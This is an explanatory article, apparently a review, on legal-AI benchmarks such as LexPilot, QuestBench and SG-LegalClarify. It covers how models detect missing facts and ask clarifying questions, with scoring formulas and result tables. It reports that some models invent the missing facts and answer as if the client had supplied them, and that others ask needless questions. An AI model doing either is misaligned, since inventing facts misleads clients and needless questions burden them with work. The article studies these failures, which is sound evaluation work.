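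A gating fact determines whether a further question arises. When an employee asks whether a two-year ban on working for competitors is too long, the length matters only if the employee agreed to the ban. A fatal prerequisite is a fact without which the client cannot succeed. A Title VII claim, for example, requires an employer with enough employees. A fact can fit more than one category. If the storeroom incident had happened in another state instead of Tennessee, the deadline could be different, and that could decide whether any claim survives.

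*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on language models from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, describes a test of 144 deficient queries, which it credits to *InsufficiencyBench*. Three of the benchmark's five authors also worked on the report. Each query lacks one to six elements, and 80 count as difficult. One query is about a goat that injured two farmhands, and it omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat.

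Both facts pass the test of materiality, because states differ on when an owner is liable for an animal without having been careless, and the farmhands need to know whom to sue. The example also shows how hard it is to write a complete list of missing facts. If the farmhands' employer owns the goat, they may have to claim under workers' compensation, an insurance scheme for injuries at work, instead of suing. Whether the employer has this insurance could then matter too, but it is not on the official list of two missing elements. Unless the query already covers the point, a model could lose credit for asking a good question.

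#### How the scoring works

In Chen and colleagues' version of the test, an LLM judge decides which missing elements the model has identified. The model can identify an element by naming it, asking about it or explaining how the answer depends on it. The judge also records any gaps the model flagged unnecessarily.

The score combines two proportions. Recall, R, is the share of the truly missing elements that the model identified. Precision, P, is the share of the gaps it flagged that were truly missing. The combined score, F2, gives more weight to recall:

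F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose one model asks about the state and the goat's owner, plus two things that are not on the list. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F2 is 0.83. Another model asks only about the state, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F2 is 0.56. Asking unnecessary questions therefore lowers the score less than missing a fact, which suits legal advice as long as the client has the patience to answer.

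Vincent and colleagues tested ten frontier models, and none scored above 0.46. A model that never flagged anything unnecessarily could reach that score by finding only about 40% of the missing elements. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model overlooked more than half of them. Some models hedged about everything, and others made up the missing facts and answered as if the client had supplied them.

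### QuestBench: one missing value

Attorneys have to decide which facts belong on *InsufficiencyBench*'s list. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this problem by using puzzles whose rules determine which fact is missing. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. If *y* is the number left, *x*₀ the number at the start and *x*₁ the number she ate, then *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ = 1. Calculating *y* requires *x*₀, so the right question is how many eggs Janet had at the start.

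Each problem in *QuestBench* consists of variables, their possible values, constraints that relate the variables, the values already known, and a target to work out. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values do not determine the target. A sufficient set is a group of variables whose values would determine the target. Every *QuestBench* problem needs only one more value, and the model picks a question from a list, so a program can check its choice exactly.

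Li and colleagues distinguish underspecification from ambiguity, in which the request itself has several meanings. "Can I get out of my lease?" is ambiguous if the tenant might mean either leaving early or having the whole contract declared invalid. Even after the tenant clarifies this, the question is still underspecified if the answer depends on a clause that nobody has read.

The benchmark contains school mathematics problems, logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice, and block-stacking planning problems. The best models of early 2025 scored over 80% on the mathematics but under 50% on the logic and planning. Newer models would probably do better. A more lasting finding is that models could often solve a complete problem but could not identify the missing value in an incomplete one. Solving a problem and asking for missing information are partly separate skills, as the *PLawBench*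 scores also suggest.

*QuestBench* also describes a method that lawyers could use. The lawyer starts with the target, finds the constraints that contain it, and checks which of their variables are unknown. If those variables depend on others, the lawyer repeats the process. In the storeroom case, the target is whether the client can still sue. The relevant rule sets a one-year limit that runs from a date the client has not given, so the lawyer asks for the date.

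### What does not carry over to law

Li and colleagues give the model the constraints, whereas a legal adviser has to know them or look them up. If the missing fact determines which rules apply, as when a tenant doesn't mention the state, the adviser cannot even settle on one set of constraints.

Legal terms are also open-textured: no list of facts settles every case to which they might apply. The first court in Huang's case treated the settlement as voluntary, and the appeal court revoked it as grossly unfair. No single missing number would have let either court calculate the answer. If a legal question counted as underspecified whenever the facts left the outcome uncertain, most disputes about fairness or reasonable care would always be underspecified, and a model could keep asking questions indefinitely. The materiality test avoids this because it depends on whether another fact would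 change the advice. When none would, the adviser should explain the remaining uncertainty and give an opinion.

Clients can also leave out several facts at once. Li and colleagues argue that enough good questions reduce a problem with several missing values to a problem with one, so a model's accuracy on the simple problems is an upper limit on its accuracy on the harder ones. But a model that can find the last missing fact may still misjudge how many are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, tests models on problems with more than one hidden value. The models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing, and their estimates got worse as the researchers hid more. A model with this weakness might ask the farmhands which state they work in, then give its advice without asking who owns the goat.

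The Harvard researchers acknowledge two simplifications that matter in law. In their problems, every question takes the same time and effort, and some set of answers is always enough to solve the problem. The farmer's lawyer, however, might have to wait days for the police to find their copy of the document. If the police had not kept one, the lawyer would have to give advice that covers both possibilities.

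### InfoGatherer: choosing the next question

When several facts are missing, a model needs a way to choose between questions. *InfoGatherer* (2026) presents a method for doing this in law and medicine. An ordinary probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so a 55% chance of winning could mean strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. *InfoGatherer* distinguishes these cases using Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them.

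The farmer's case gives a simplified example, with invented numbers. Before any questions, the model assigns 0.20 of its belief to the farmer winning and 0.10 to the farmer losing, and leaves 0.70 undecided. It can ask what the document said about the cornstalks, or whether anyone saw Chen take them. An answer about the document is strong evidence, which puts 0.80 on one outcome and leaves 0.20 undecided. An answer about witnesses is weak evidence, which puts 0.20 on one outcome and leaves 0.80 undecided.

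| Answer | Farmer wins | Farmer loses | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The document did not mention the cornstalks | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The document gave Chen the cornstalks | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Somebody saw Chen take them | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Nobody saw Chen take them | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The model combines old and new beliefs by multiplying them in pairs. If the document did not mention the cornstalks, the belief in winning is (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.76. The old belief in losing (0.10) contradicts the new evidence for winning (0.80), so *InfoGatherer* follows Yager's rule and adds their product, 0.08, to the undecided belief. Contradictory evidence makes the model less certain, as it should if a client says two things that cannot both be true.

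Next, the model compares the questions by how much ignorance each is likely to remove. If both answers to each question are equally likely, the question about the document would leave an average of 0.26 undecided and the question about witnesses 0.59, so the model asks about the document. *InfoGatherer* measures ignorance with the part of the Deng entropy formula that multiplies the belief in each group of *n* outcomes by log(2ⁿ − 1). With two outcomes and base-2 logarithms, this value starts at 1.11 and would fall to about 0.41 after the question about the document, but only to 0.94 after the one about witnesses. Once ignorance is low enough, *InfoGatherer* switches to questions that help it decide between the remaining outcomes.

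To decide when to stop asking questions, the model splits the undecided belief equally between the outcomes. At the start, this gives the farmer a 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 chance of winning. If the document did not mention the cornstalks, the chance rises to 0.87, and a model with a threshold of 0.85 would stop and answer. If the document gave the cornstalks to Chen, the chance of losing is 0.81, which is below the threshold, so the model would ask another question. A model that runs out of turns before reaching the threshold declines to answer.

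In the full method, a language model reads legal sources and builds a network of facts that bear on the outcome, and each answer changes beliefs throughout the network. The researchers tested it on 211 legal questions adapted from US bar examination material, with the facts available only through follow-up questions. It did better than the comparison methods, in fewer turns, in both law and medicine.

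These questions came with four possible answers, though, and a real client does not supply a list of possible outcomes. The beliefs also come from a language model's reading of the sources, so the conclusion can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The stopping rule could also end the questioning too early. If a client is probably within the deadline, confirming it would barely change the model's beliefs, so the model could reach its threshold without asking about the deadline, even though it is material and a lawyer would ask.

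### Removing one fact at a time

Researchers can also examine whether a model's answer depends on the facts that matter. *A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* sets open-ended legal research tasks based on real disputes and their outcomes, then creates further versions by removing individual facts. It assesses answers on ten criteria developed with expert advice, including factual accuracy, reasoning, support from citations and practical usefulness.

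A fact is material if it changes the correct advice. Researchers can test whether it also changes the model's advice by removing it and comparing the answers. If the model gives the same confident answer without a material fact, it either never used the fact or assumed a value for it. If removing an immaterial fact changes the conclusion, the model may have relied on something irrelevant, or its answer may just have varied between runs, as language models' answers often do. Researchers therefore need to run each version more than once.

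Deleting a sentence does not always remove the fact. If an editor cut the date on which Huang signed the settlement but left the date of discharge and the statement that Huang signed that same day, any careful reader could work out the signing date. *PROSE* (2026), a method for editing the facts of criminal cases, requires that after the editor deletes the support for a necessary condition of the charge, the remaining facts do not reasonably imply that condition. The editor also may not write that the deleted event did not happen, because that would add a new fact instead of leaving a gap. The correct label for the edited case is that the facts do not establish the charge. A criminal court would have to treat the gap as a failure of proof, but a lawyer at a first meeting can still ask the client about it.

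## Testing the same case with and without the missing facts

A model may get an incomplete case wrong because a fact is missing, because the case is hard, or because it depends on a rule the model has not learned. To help separate these causes, a paired design tests the model on a complete and an incomplete version of the same case. The parties, the law and the correct outcome are the same in both, so if the model does worse on the incomplete version, the missing facts are the likely cause.

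Testing a model on only one version of a case can give misleading results. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test of AI agents, starts from the observation that when tasks are fully specified, an agent that would silently guess at a missing requirement can score the same as one that would ask about it. Testing only on incomplete cases rewards asking too many questions.

Pairs also let researchers test three abilities separately. In another *LexPilot* case, a client paid 278 yuan for a two-day group tour of a grassland, came home with dysentery, and wants the travel agency to refund the fee and pay the medical bills. The missing fact is whether the meals arranged by the agency caused the illness. The model first has to decide whether to ask anything. Then it has to ask something useful, such as where the client ate and whether others in the group fell ill, rather than what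 the medicine cost. Once the client replies, it has to reach the right conclusion. A wrong final answer could come from a failure at any of these steps, so Zhang and colleagues set a separate task for each.

### How LexPilot makes its pairs

*LexPilot* uses 432 first-instance judgments, 12 for each of 36 common types of claim, from divorce to construction contracts. In each judgment, the court stated which points the outcome depended on. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, extracted the facts that decided each point and then wrote two conversations between the plaintiff and a lawyer. In both, the client begins with a short description and adds facts as the lawyer asks for them. The client reveals the deciding facts in only one of them. Both have the same number of turns, so a model can't tell them apart by counting turns. The 864 conversations average about 400 Chinese characters and six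 turns.

Two legal experts wrote a sample pair for each type of claim and later checked all the generated pairs. They compared each incomplete conversation with the court's reasoning, and if the remaining facts still supported a definite conclusion, they deleted more facts. They also added any facts missing from the complete conversations.

Each expert spent 12 hours on 216 judgments, or just over three minutes per judgment, checking the extracted facts, both conversations and the removal of personal details. *PLawBench*'s experts spent about three hours on each item, although that included writing it. With so little time per judgment, *LexPilot*'s experts may have missed gaps in some of the "complete" conversations, and a model that asked about such a gap would lose credit for a good question.

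### Deciding whether to ask

In the first task, the model reads a conversation and either predicts the verdict or asks a question. If the facts support a chain of legal reasoning, the model must predict whether the court will support, partly support or dismiss each claim. If a legally required element is missing, the model must name it, explain why it matters and ask about it. Zhang and colleagues call these instructions LexAwN and adapted them from a method for getting software agents to ask when a user's request leaves out something they need.

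The model may ask only one question per turn, which keeps it from overwhelming the client and encourages clearer replies. LexAwN tells the model only that the facts may be complete or may lack something important, so the model has to judge whether anything is missing, whereas *PLawBench*'s prompt tells it that there are gaps to find.

The score for this task is called Macro-F1. Suppose a model reads ten incomplete and ten complete conversations, and asks a question in eight of the incomplete ones and four of the complete ones. It was right to ask in 8 of 12 cases, a precision of 0.67, and it found 8 of the 10 incomplete conversations, a recall of 0.80. F1 combines the two with equal weight:

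F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The model predicted a verdict in the other eight cases and was right to do so in six. For the complete conversations, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, here 0.70. A model that always asked a question would get an F1 of 0.67 for the incomplete conversations and zero for the complete ones, so its Macro-F1 would be 0.33. Choosing at random would give about 0.50.

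Zhang and colleagues tested eight general models and two Chinese legal models, LegalOne-8B and LawLLM-7B, five times each. The table's last column gives the results of the second task, in which the model has to ask a useful question.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Predicted a verdict though facts were missing | Asked though facts were complete | Asked a useful question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.721 | 16% | 39% | 74% |
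| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.707 | 19% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.704 | 20% | 38% | 69% |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.677 | 23% | 41% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.650 | 22% | 47% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.640 | 27% | 45% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.633 | 28% | 45% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.615 | 29% | 47% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.596 | 28% | 52% | 68% |
| LawLLM-7B | 0.419 | 68% | 47% | 39% |

The best model, Claude Opus 5, did only a little better than the imaginary one above. Nine of the ten models asked unnecessary questions more often than they answered too early. LawLLM-7B did worse than chance, because it was more likely to ask when the facts were complete than when some were missing.

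The models in *LexPilot*'s pilot study, which were given no such instructions, rarely told users that anything was missing. With LexAwN, every model except LawLLM-7B asked a question in at least 70% of the incomplete cases. The models were newer and the consultations were different, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. The instructions also made models ask questions when nothing was missing, so it is not clear how much better the models became at distinguishing incomplete cases from complete ones.

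The over-asking figures may be too harsh. The three leading models were counted as over-asking at almost the same rate, perhaps because they were all reacting to real gaps in the same conversations. A client's story can also be complete without being proven. If the farmer had said that the settlement document did not mention the cornstalks, a careful lawyer would still ask to see the document. The court's judgment rests on evidence that both sides had a chance to challenge, whereas the model has only the client's word.

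### Asking the right thing

In the second task, all the conversations are incomplete, and the instructions state this. The model has to ask a question, so the task tests how well it asks separately from whether it decides to ask. It gets two chances to ask one question, and one acceptable question is enough to pass. An LLM judge accepts a question if the answer would help settle the point the court identified as in dispute, and if the known facts contain enough for the client to give a substantive answer.

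Claude Opus 5, again the best model, failed to ask about any of the missing facts in about 26% of cases. The limit of two questions makes this a test of priorities as well as knowledge, because a model can't ask about everything. If a case depends on two missing facts, a model passes by asking about either one.

LegalOne-8B's results show that the first two abilities are partly separate. Although it is a small model, it was better than all five open general models at deciding whether to ask, but better than only one of them, MiniMax-M3, at asking a useful question. Perhaps its legal training taught it to recognize a complete case but not how to interview, although Zhang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

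#### Which gaps the models found hardest

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the disputes by type and compared the results of the three leading models. These models asked the most useful questions in disputes over liability, such as who was at fault for a fire, or ownership, such as who owned a house that several relatives claimed. They did worst when the court had to determine an amount, such as the outstanding balance of a loan or the value of damaged trees.

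A missing fact about ownership is often obvious from the claim itself. Someone who asks for half of a flat has to explain why half of it is theirs, so it is easy to notice if they don't say who paid. An account of a loan dispute may contain a dozen dates and payments, which makes a missing payment harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that scattered figures make it difficult for models to identify which fact needs clarifying. Disputes about amounts are common in the financial and service contract cases, where the models' questions were also less useful.

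Those contract cases are also legally more complex, as measured by the average number of legal provisions the courts cited. The models did worse on both tasks for types of claim with more provisions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the numbers and how much from the law.

### From questions to a verdict

In the third task, the model predicts what the court decided on each of the plaintiff's claims, 657 in all. Zhang and colleagues compare its predictions from the incomplete conversation alone, from the incomplete conversation plus up to three questions to a simulated client, and from the complete conversation.

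They score the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as heavily as confusing either with "partly supported". This weighting is sensible because a client who expects to win everything and gets nothing has received much worse advice than one who expects the same and gets half.

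Asking questions improved the scores of eight of the ten models. The other two, MiniMax-M3 and LawLLM-7B, did slightly worse, but by less than their scores varied between runs. Even after asking questions, the models scored on average 23.84% below their results with complete conversations. Without questions, they scored about 31% below by the same calculation, so asking recovered only about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing facts.

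A further experiment on the three leading models helps explain why. Zhang and colleagues showed each model the hidden facts and had it write some questions that would bring them out and others that would miss them. A fresh copy of the model, which had not been shown the hidden facts, then read the resulting conversation and predicted the verdict. The table shows these two conditions alongside the original three.

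| What the model had to go on | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete conversation plus questions that missed the hidden facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Incomplete conversation, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Incomplete conversation plus the model's own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Incomplete conversation plus questions that recovered the hidden facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
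| Complete conversation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

All three models predicted less accurately after a question-and-answer exchange that missed the hidden facts than they did with no exchange, perhaps because the irrelevant answers distracted them.

The gap between the last two rows is more surprising. In the fourth row, the model has every hidden fact but still scores 0.09 to 0.10 below its result for the complete conversation. This gap accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss that remained after the models asked their own questions, so better questions alone would recover only about a third.

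There are two plausible reasons. The models may make poorer use of a fact that arrives late, in reply to a question, than of one given at the start, which would be a real weakness in a legal assistant. Or the two conversations may differ in more than the hidden facts, since a model wrote both and the experts then added missing facts to the complete one. In that case, some of the 23.84% has nothing to do with interviewing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in context and presentation may contribute. A simple check would be to take the complete conversation and move only the sentences that contain the hidden facts to the end, as the client's answers.

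Models seem to have some trouble with late information. In another experiment, the client first gave an incomplete or mistaken answer, then corrected it unprompted in the next turn. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.450, although it had the correct fact by the end. When the client was vague at first but gave the fact if the model asked again, the score fell less, to 0.478. The other two models showed the same pattern. Outside law, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) removed information from long, multi-step tasks and let AI agents question a simulated user. Misreading replies, asking poor questions and over-asking were among the faults that varied most between models.

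No model scored above 0.646, even with complete conversations. Some of that shortfall must come from legal errors, but some is unavoidable because the model receives only the plaintiff's account and judges have discretion over matters such as the size of an award. The difference between a model's scores in two conditions is therefore more informative than either score alone.

### SG-LegalClarify: the same test under Singapore law

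Scale AI (2026) announced its project with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in July, saying the benchmark would test whether models can identify missing facts and ask useful questions about them, as well as whether they know Singapore law. The results followed in November. Lawyers with expertise in Singapore law wrote 1,100 questions, 760 of which deliberately omit facts needed for the correct answer. Each of the 760 has a twin that includes those facts, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios, of which 1,100 are complete and 760 incomplete.

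In Sehwag's example, someone caught speeding on an expressway asks what the penalty will be. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed, and how many demerit points the driver already has. A model can ask a simulated user for these facts. Three LLM judges then mark its answer against criteria written by experts. There are 12,546 criteria in all, covering whether the model identified the issues, recalled the right law, applied it to the facts and reached the correct conclusion.

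Nineteen models took the test, with and without web search. Search raised the average share of mandatory criteria they satisfied from 53.8% to 63.0%, and the best score from 69.8% to 77.8%. Recalling the law remained a weakness even with search, as models met only 56.5% of the criteria for it.

The results on missing facts are poor:

- Models asked no question at all in about 39% of the incomplete scenarios, without web search.
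- They asked about only 39% of the relevant missing facts on average. The match with the previous figure is a coincidence.
- They asked needless questions in about 28% of the scenarios that already contained enough information.

If the average for relevant facts includes the scenarios in which models asked nothing, models that did ask covered about 64% of the missing facts. In the speeding case, that would mean asking about two of the three missing facts. Failing to ask any questions would then be the bigger problem, but stopping too soon would also be serious.

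Asking about every missing fact did not guarantee a correct answer either. In trials with web search where a model did so, it reached the correct conclusion 55.6% of the time, a wrong one 32.1% of the time, and no conclusion 12.3% of the time. Sehwag rightly presents this as evidence that asking the right questions is not enough. But these trials are not a random sample. A model is more likely to ask about every missing fact when there is only one, and models that ask better questions may also be better at legal reasoning, so the share of correct conclusions across all incomplete scenarios could well be lower.

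If models with web search also reached the correct conclusion in about 56% of the complete versions of the same questions, having to gather the facts would not have lowered their accuracy, and their errors would be errors of law. If they were right in 80%, something would have gone wrong between receiving the answers and using them. SG-LegalClarify's design makes this comparison possible, but the announcement doesn't include the figure for it, scores for individual models, or the instructions the models received. Scale AI plans to release part of the benchmark, which would let other researchers work some of this out.

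A benchmark could also test more directly whether the law is the problem by removing law instead of facts. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) does this for Korean law, with 279 such questions drawn from 22 legal consultations. The model receives all the statutes needed to answer, only some of them, or one that is insufficient or inappropriate. It must then pick the missing statute from a list or choose "No additional legal reference". A similar version of SG-LegalClarify, with complete facts and the right statutes supplied, would make it easier to explain the 32.1% of wrong conclusions.

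### Needless questions and premature answers

On average, the ten models in *LexPilot* gave a premature verdict in 28% of incomplete cases and asked a needless question in 44% of complete ones. The pattern is reversed in SG-LegalClarify, where the corresponding rates are about 39% and 28%.

LexAwN and SG-LegalClarify differ in law, models and language, so there is no single explanation, but the instructions probably matter a good deal. LexAwN makes the model first compare the facts with the legal requirements, which encourages it to find something missing. If SG-LegalClarify's instructions merely allowed questions, models would ask fewer, both useful and useless. A developer can probably make a model ask somewhat more or fewer questions by rewording the prompt. Getting it to ask fewer useless questions while also missing fewer important facts is harder, and would be better evidence of skill.

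A needless question is usually a less serious error than a premature answer. The question usually takes a minute of the client's time, while the premature answer can lose them a valid claim or lead to a hopeless lawsuit. Suppose an extra question costs the client the equivalent of 10 yuan in time and annoyance, and a premature answer costs 500 yuan on average. If the question would bring out the missing fact, it is worth asking whenever the chance that something is missing exceeds 10/500, or 2%, so a lawyer should ask even when the story is probably complete. Zhang and colleagues also consider premature judgments a much greater risk, and they report accuracy on complete and incomplete conversations separately because Macro-F1 does not distinguish between the two errors.

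A premature answer is even worse if nobody is there to correct it. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that people without a lawyer write the accounts most likely to mislead a model and are least able to notice its errors. About three quarters of the civil cases filed in US state courts each year have at least one party without a lawyer. A lawyer who read the answer "you can absolutely sue" would ask what the farmer's document said, but a farmer without a lawyer might go to court and pay the fee.

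Asking too many questions also does harm, and the harm grows with each question. A client who has answered six pointless questions may give up before the seventh, which could be the one that matters. Someone with an eviction hearing the next morning may need imperfect advice now. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, treats both premature conclusions and needless abstention as dangers to patients, since a doctor who abstains when the available facts are sufficient delays treatment for no reason. In *LexPilot*, irrelevant questions also made the verdict predictions less accurate. The 2% threshold applies only to a question that would find the missing fact.

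Lou and Shin worry that progress on ordinary benchmarks could make premature answers more common. They cite 2025 research in which extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. The three leading models in *LexPilot* show no such conflict. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash rank in the same order at predicting verdicts from complete facts and at noticing that facts are missing. But comparing different companies' models can't show how one kind of training affects a single model, so the concern may still be justified.

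### When the answer is "it depends"

A model that notices a missing fact can ask about it or explain what follows under each possibility. Zhang and colleagues print a good example of the second approach, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reply to the labourer whose legal employer could be either Shi or the foreman Wang. According to the reply, Shi alone has to pay if Shi was the employer. If Shi subcontracted the work to Wang, then Wang has to pay, and Shi may share the liability if Wang lacked the legal qualifications to employ people. The reply recommends suing both.

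Advising the labourer to sue both men is arguably better than asking who the employer was. The labourer had forgotten what the agreement said, so the question might have produced only "I don't know". The advice gives the labourer a next step whatever the agreement says.

*LexPilot*'s scoring has no category for such a reply. In the first task, the LLM judge classifies each response as either a predicted verdict or a question. If a reply contains both, the judge goes by whichever dominates, so a tentative prediction followed by a request for a crucial fact counts as a question. A conditional answer without a question fits neither category, but the judge still has to choose one. In the verdict task, the model has to give a single prediction for each claim, so it can't answer "supported if Shi was the employer". Requiring a single prediction is reasonable for measuring accuracy against a court's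 decision, but it rules out an answer that a good lawyer might give.

*InsufficiencyBench* can more easily credit a conditional answer. It tests whether a model recognises that a query lacks material information, identifies what is missing and refrains from a premature conclusion, and a conditional answer can do all of this without asking a question. Sehwag does not say whether a conditional answer counts as a conclusion in SG-LegalClarify, so some of the 12.3% of trials without a conclusion may have ended in useful advice.

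A conditional answer should count as success at noticing the gap. It should also count as good advice only if the client can check the condition without legal training. The farmer can look at the document, or ask the police for a copy, and see whether it mentions the cornstalks. But telling Huang, who signed a settlement on leaving hospital, "you can revoke the agreement if it was grossly unfair" would not help, because whether it was grossly unfair is the legal question Huang needs answered.

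Conditional answers work best when few facts are missing, or when the client can't supply them. If one fact is missing and has two possible values, the model has two outcomes to explain. With three such facts, it could have eight. The speeding driver's case has even more, because speed and demerit points can each take many values. The model could print the whole table of penalties, but the driver would find it much easier to answer three short questions.

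Some conditional answers are also unnecessary, because the missing fact would not change the conclusion. *ClinDet-Bench* requires a model to check this even for unlikely values of the fact. A legal model that says "it depends" in such a case makes the same mistake as one that asks a needless question, and a benchmark should mark it down in the same way.

Checking whether a conditional answer is legally correct is harder, even with paired cases. The court's decision shows what follows from the facts it found. The judgment confirms that the farmer loses if the document gave Chen the cornstalks, but no court has ruled on what happens if it didn't, so an expert would have to write that half of the answer key.

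## Clients who answer: recorded dialogues and simulated clients

A model might ask the farmer what the document said about the cornstalks. *PLawBench* scores only the questions, so nobody has to answer them, but a benchmark that also scores the final advice needs a client who can answer. The answers could come from a recording of a real consultation, a language model playing the client, or a person who talks to the model being tested.

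Testing models with human clients would be the most convincing method, but it would be slow and expensive. *DLawBench* tests 26 models on 461 cases with four kinds of client, which comes to almost 48,000 consultations of up to ten questions each. People also forget, tire and improvise, so no two models would face quite the same client. *DLawBench* and *LexPilot* therefore use simulated clients. The 16 students in Zhang and colleagues' pilot study wrote accounts in the role of the client, but were not asked any questions.

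Recordings of real clients have a different weakness. They contain answers only to the questions one lawyer asked, so there is no reply to any other question a model might generate. One way around this is to turn the recording into a list of facts and have a language model answer from the list.

### Consultations from live streams

Licensed lawyers in China hold live consultations on short-video platforms and later publish representative cases as educational videos. For *LeCoDe*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 235 hours of these videos. Software transcribed the speech and separated the speakers, and the language model Qwen-max made a first attempt at identifying the lawyer. The dataset has 3,696 consultations, averaging almost 30 turns each.

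The final version of *LeCoDe* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical exchange. A client says that the police have detained a friend for theft. The lawyer asks what the friend stole, how many, what the police valued the goods at, and whether he has any convictions from the past five years. The goods were car tyres, 24 according to the friend and 80 according to the victim, and the police valued them at 3,000 yuan. The client thinks the friend was also arrested a year or two ago. The lawyer recommends finding out whether the friend counts as a repeat offender and then considering a bail application.

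This client is speaking for a friend and isn't sure about the most important fact, the friend's record. An invented client would probably give a tidier account. But the collection isn't a representative sample of people who need a lawyer. The lawyers chose which cases to publish, and the most common criminal topics include rape, homicide and intentional injury. Clients who know that strangers are listening may also hold back more than they would in a lawyer's office.

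Twelve annotators corrected the transcripts and labelled the purpose of each utterance, such as a clarifying question from the lawyer or information the client volunteered. They also replaced the code words that speakers use to get past the platforms' filters, such as "hat uncle" for a police officer. Eight annotators with legal education then listed the key facts, about nine per consultation, and summarised the lawyer's advice. They scored each fact's importance as three if it directly affects how the law classifies the case or who is liable, two if it is useful background, and one if it is an opinion or procedural detail. In a trial run, annotators agreed on 88% of the purpose labels and 80% of the importance scores.

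The key facts come only from what clients told the lawyer on the live stream. The annotators had no court record to check them against, so if a client lied, the lie became a key fact.

### Scoring the questions and the advice

Yuan and colleagues set aside 740 of the consultations for testing. The model receives the client's opening query and can ask up to ten questions, one at a time, before it must give advice. Qwen-max plays the client and answers from the list of key facts.

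Recall is the share of key facts that come out during the conversation. Weighted recall also weights each fact by its importance. Suppose a case has three key facts, worth three points, two points and one point. A model that brings out only the most important one has a recall of 1/3 but a weighted recall of 3/6.

Another score, called NDCG, rewards a model for getting the important facts early. It divides the points for the fact in position *i* by log₂(*i* + 1), adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible order. If the model brings out all three facts but starts with the least important and leaves the two-point fact until last, its total is:

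1/log₂2 + 3/log₂3 + 2/log₂4 = 1 + 1.89 + 1 = 3.89

The best order would give 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76, so the model's NDCG is 3.89/4.76 = 0.82. A lawyer who asked about the farmer's document before the price of cornstalks would get credit for that order under NDCG, but not under a plain count of facts. Yuan and colleagues also report recall after the first five questions and the average number of questions asked.

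Two automatic measures compare the advice with the annotators' summary of what the real lawyer recommended, one by shared wording and the other by similarity of meaning. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, marks the advice from 1 to 10 for professionalism, fluency, completeness, client satisfaction and safety, and gives an overall mark. The table shows the overall mark out of 100.

| Model | Key facts brought out | Average number of questions | Overall advice score |
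|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 39.8% | 10.0 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.9% | 4.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 10.0 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| ChatLaw, a legal model | 16.7% | 4.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on real lawyers' words | 37.2% | 9.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on one question per key fact | 53.8% | 9.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on questions covering up to three key facts | 51.0% | 6.6 | 59.5 |

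These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the weak link between how many key facts a model brings out and how well its advice scores may persist. DeepSeek-R1 brought out only 27.6% of the key facts, fewer than the small Qwen2.5-7B, yet got the highest advice score. The judge probably gives high scores to well-organised general advice, which a strong model can write with few facts about the client. A high advice score is therefore poor evidence that a model interviewed the client well.

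Asking more questions did not help much either. Qwen-max always used all ten questions, but it had brought out 31.2% of the key facts after five, and the last five added less than nine percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo had brought out 34.4% after five questions and usually stopped there. Yuan and colleagues also tried showing eleven models two sample consultations beforehand, which lowered recall for six of them but improved the advice of eight.

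Training made a bigger difference. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate real lawyers raised its recall by only about six points, while training it on questions that Qwen-max had written to match the key facts raised recall by almost 23. Perhaps this is because real lawyers say a lot besides questions, whereas each artificial question has a clear target. The trained model may also have learned what kinds of fact these annotators tend to list, which would help less with other clients. Qwen-max wrote the training questions, played the client and decided which key facts had come out, and this could favour its own questions or models trained on them.

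#### Why full recall is the wrong target

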